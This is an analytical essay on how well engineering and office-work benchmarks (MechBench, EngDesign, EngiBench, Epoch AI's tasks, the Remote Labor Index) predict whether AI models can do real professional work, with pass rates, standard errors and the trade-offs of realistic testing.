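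The 35 path-following designs that no model solved account for 6.4 of the roughly 40 points that GPT-5.6 Sol lost on the challenge tier.

### Designs tested by simulation

*EngDesign* extends this kind of testing to nine fields: operating systems, computer architecture, control, mechanical systems, structures, digital hardware, analog circuits, robotics and signal processing. Guo and colleagues gave each model three attempts at each task, and an attempt passed only if the design met every requirement in simulation.

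The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.4% of its attempts, and GPT-4o passed 15.7%. These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current pass rates. The pattern across fields may last longer. o3 passed 63% of its attempts in robotics but 24% in mechanical systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result on structures, at 50%, but passed nothing in mechanical systems or computer architecture. An engineer choosing between them would have needed the result for the relevant field.

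No model passed any of the analog circuit tasks. The reference designs show that the tasks are possible, but the models could also have scored zero because the grading program misread their designs. There are only five analog tasks, so a fault in the software they share could affect all the results in that field.

A pass rate of 34% can also leave out a lot of partial success. The tasks average 4.7 separately graded requirements, so a model with an independent 80% chance of meeting each one would pass about 35% of the time.

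*EngDesign* is closer to engineering work than an exam is, but its tasks are still well specified. When building the benchmark, the researchers used a language model to check whether each description contained enough information to solve the problem. If the model flagged something missing, they worked with the task's author to supply it. This prevents ill-posed items, but it also removes the engineer's job of finding gaps in the specification. Clients rarely provide a complete one, and an engineer who doesn't notice what is missing may design the wrong thing.

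### Open-ended problems and human scores

The 43 open-ended problems in *EngiBench* keep some of that uncertainty. A good answer has to pick out the relevant information, apply engineering knowledge, balance conflicting aims and allow for unknowns, such as the weather on the day a delivery drone flies. Language models scored the answers against rubrics, and people then reviewed and adjusted every score.

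Human solutions averaged 8.74 out of 10. The 16 models tested were from the early 2025 generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best came close to 7.0, while the small ones stayed below 4. As with *EngDesign*, the size of the gap between humans and models is out of date.

*EngiBench* calls the human solvers experts, but their solutions came from prize-winning competition entries and, for the reworded versions, from top students. Their scores therefore don't show how an ordinary practising engineer would do. The winning entries are an unusually strong sample because judges had selected them from all the entries. The reference solutions also came from top-ranked winners, so the rubrics may suit the way winners write. These factors probably widen the gap between human and model scores.

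*EngiBench* also tested whether scores on its exam-style levels predict scores on its open-ended level. They generally do, but GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 did better on open-ended problems than their exam scores suggested, and Llama 4 did worse. In one case, Llama 4 scored 0 for balancing competing aims because it did not analyze the trade-offs, while GPT-4.1 compared the options systematically and scored 7.5.

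Part of the overall correlation comes from the wide range of model sizes. The 16 models include some with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and others many times larger, and a much larger model tends to be better at everything. A buyer is more likely to choose between two leading models with similar exam scores, and the correlation is less useful for that choice.

### Leading models on real office work

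Epoch AI tested leading models on tasks from its own work. The tasks involved research, data analysis and graphics about AI rather than engineering, but unlike exam questions, they required the models to gather context, use tools and decide what mattered. People then graded the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague.

Six models attempted 11 work tasks in the first round, which Epoch AI described in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two also scored similarly on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, with 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

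*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the next versions of both models and four other models. The two lead the index, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Benchmark scores can therefore identify the best available model without showing that its work is good enough.

With so few tasks, only a large difference between two models is reliable. If the difference varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average difference over 11 tasks is 20/√11, or 6.0 points, and the 95% interval extends about 13 points either way. A lead of 10 points could then be due to chance.

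The index averages over many kinds of work, so two models can tie on it even if one is reliably worse at the particular mix of tasks in one office. Such a gap would not prove that the index is wrong. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering.

In the October round, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that an exam question would not have tested for. It ran an experiment on other language models but set their length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An exam author would have set the limit in advance, so GPT-6 Astra would have had no chance to make the mistake or overlook it. An engineer in a test laboratory might make a similar mistake by reporting the effect of a badly mounted sensor as a weakness in the material.

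Hong and colleagues stress that a manager would still reject work that scores 65% or send it back for revision. The models may have earned their points on the easier criteria, so the remaining 35% could take more than a third of the total effort. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

The choice of tasks makes the models look somewhat worse. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop tasks once models can do them, only tasks that models can't yet do will remain. The filter in *Humanity's Last Exam* had a similar effect on its questions.

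Results are similar on projects with paying clients. The Remote Labor Index covers freelance work that includes computer-aided design and architecture, and human evaluators compare each result with one by a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, although it solved 87% of the corrected FrontierMath problems in the first three tiers. GPT-5.5, which scores 95.8 on the standard tier of *MechBench*, did so on 6.3%. The subjects differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a benchmark score in the nineties should not be read as a forecast of how many projects a model can complete to a professional standard.

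### The case for exam questions

The most obvious advantage of exam questions is that a program can score thousands of replies in minutes once experts have written the answer key. A benchmark can therefore include thousands of short questions and cover most branches of a field, while a set of a few dozen projects will miss many of them.

Exam questions also test prerequisites well. Someone who can't calculate the stress in a beam can't design a safe bridge, so a low score is strong evidence that a model isn't ready for the work, though a high score is only weak evidence that it is. The *MechBench* results fit this pattern. All four models that scored below 90 on the standard tier scored below 20 on the challenge tier, while the three that scored above 95 on the standard tier scored from 47 to 60 on the challenge tier.

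A failure on a short question is also easier to explain. If a model gets the stress in a beam wrong, a reviewer can find the faulty step, but if it designs a bridge that collapses in simulation, the cause could be the loads, the choice of material, a misunderstood requirement or a coordinate typed into the wrong field. Developers who want to improve a model need both kinds of test, because short questions help them locate the cause of a failure in a design project.

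Exam scores may deserve more trust than the realistic tests suggest. An engineer can frame the problem and leave the calculations to a good model, which is close to the conditions of an exam. Accuracy on well-specified calculations is nearly the right measure for that use, but it is the wrong one when a firm wants the model to do the whole task.

### The costs of realism

Realistic tasks take much longer to write and grade, so there are fewer of them. The last column of the table gives the standard error for a model that passes half of the items, treating each item as a single pass or fail.

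| Test | Items | Scoring | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MechBench*, standard tier | 1,791 | Matching and rubrics | 1.2 points |
| *MechBench*, challenge tier | 550 | Program | 2.1 points |
| *EngDesign* | 101 | Simulation | 5.0 points |
| *EngiBench*, open-ended level | 43 | Rubrics, with human review | 7.6 points |
| Epoch AI's tasks, October 2026 | 11 | Human graders | 15.1 points |

Partial credit makes the actual errors smaller, especially for the last two tests in the table, but the most realistic test is still the least precise.

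Scoring also becomes more subjective. Two engineers can agree that a stress is 140 megapascals but disagree about whether a report is clear enough to send to a client. In the October round, Fable 5.1 lost credit for a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer had produced a simple one, though another organisation might have accepted the cluttered chart. A standard based on one employer's preferences is valid for that employer, but other firms can't assume their own staff would give the same grades.

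Results also depend on the tools around the model. The best initial result on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. Newer models reached 6.3% to 15.8%, but they also had stronger scaffolding, the software that lets a model open files, run programs and check its work, so some of the improvement may come from that software. An exam question without tools avoids this problem, but it tests the model under conditions in which few engineers would use it.

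Ranking first on a test of realistic work doesn't guarantee that a model will do every job well either. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven domains, including chip design, hardware design and materials science, but described it as bad at software engineering. The same model fell short of the employee standard on Epoch's tasks. A firm that designs pumps would learn more from testing a model on a dozen of its own past projects, with the engineers who did them as graders, than from either result.
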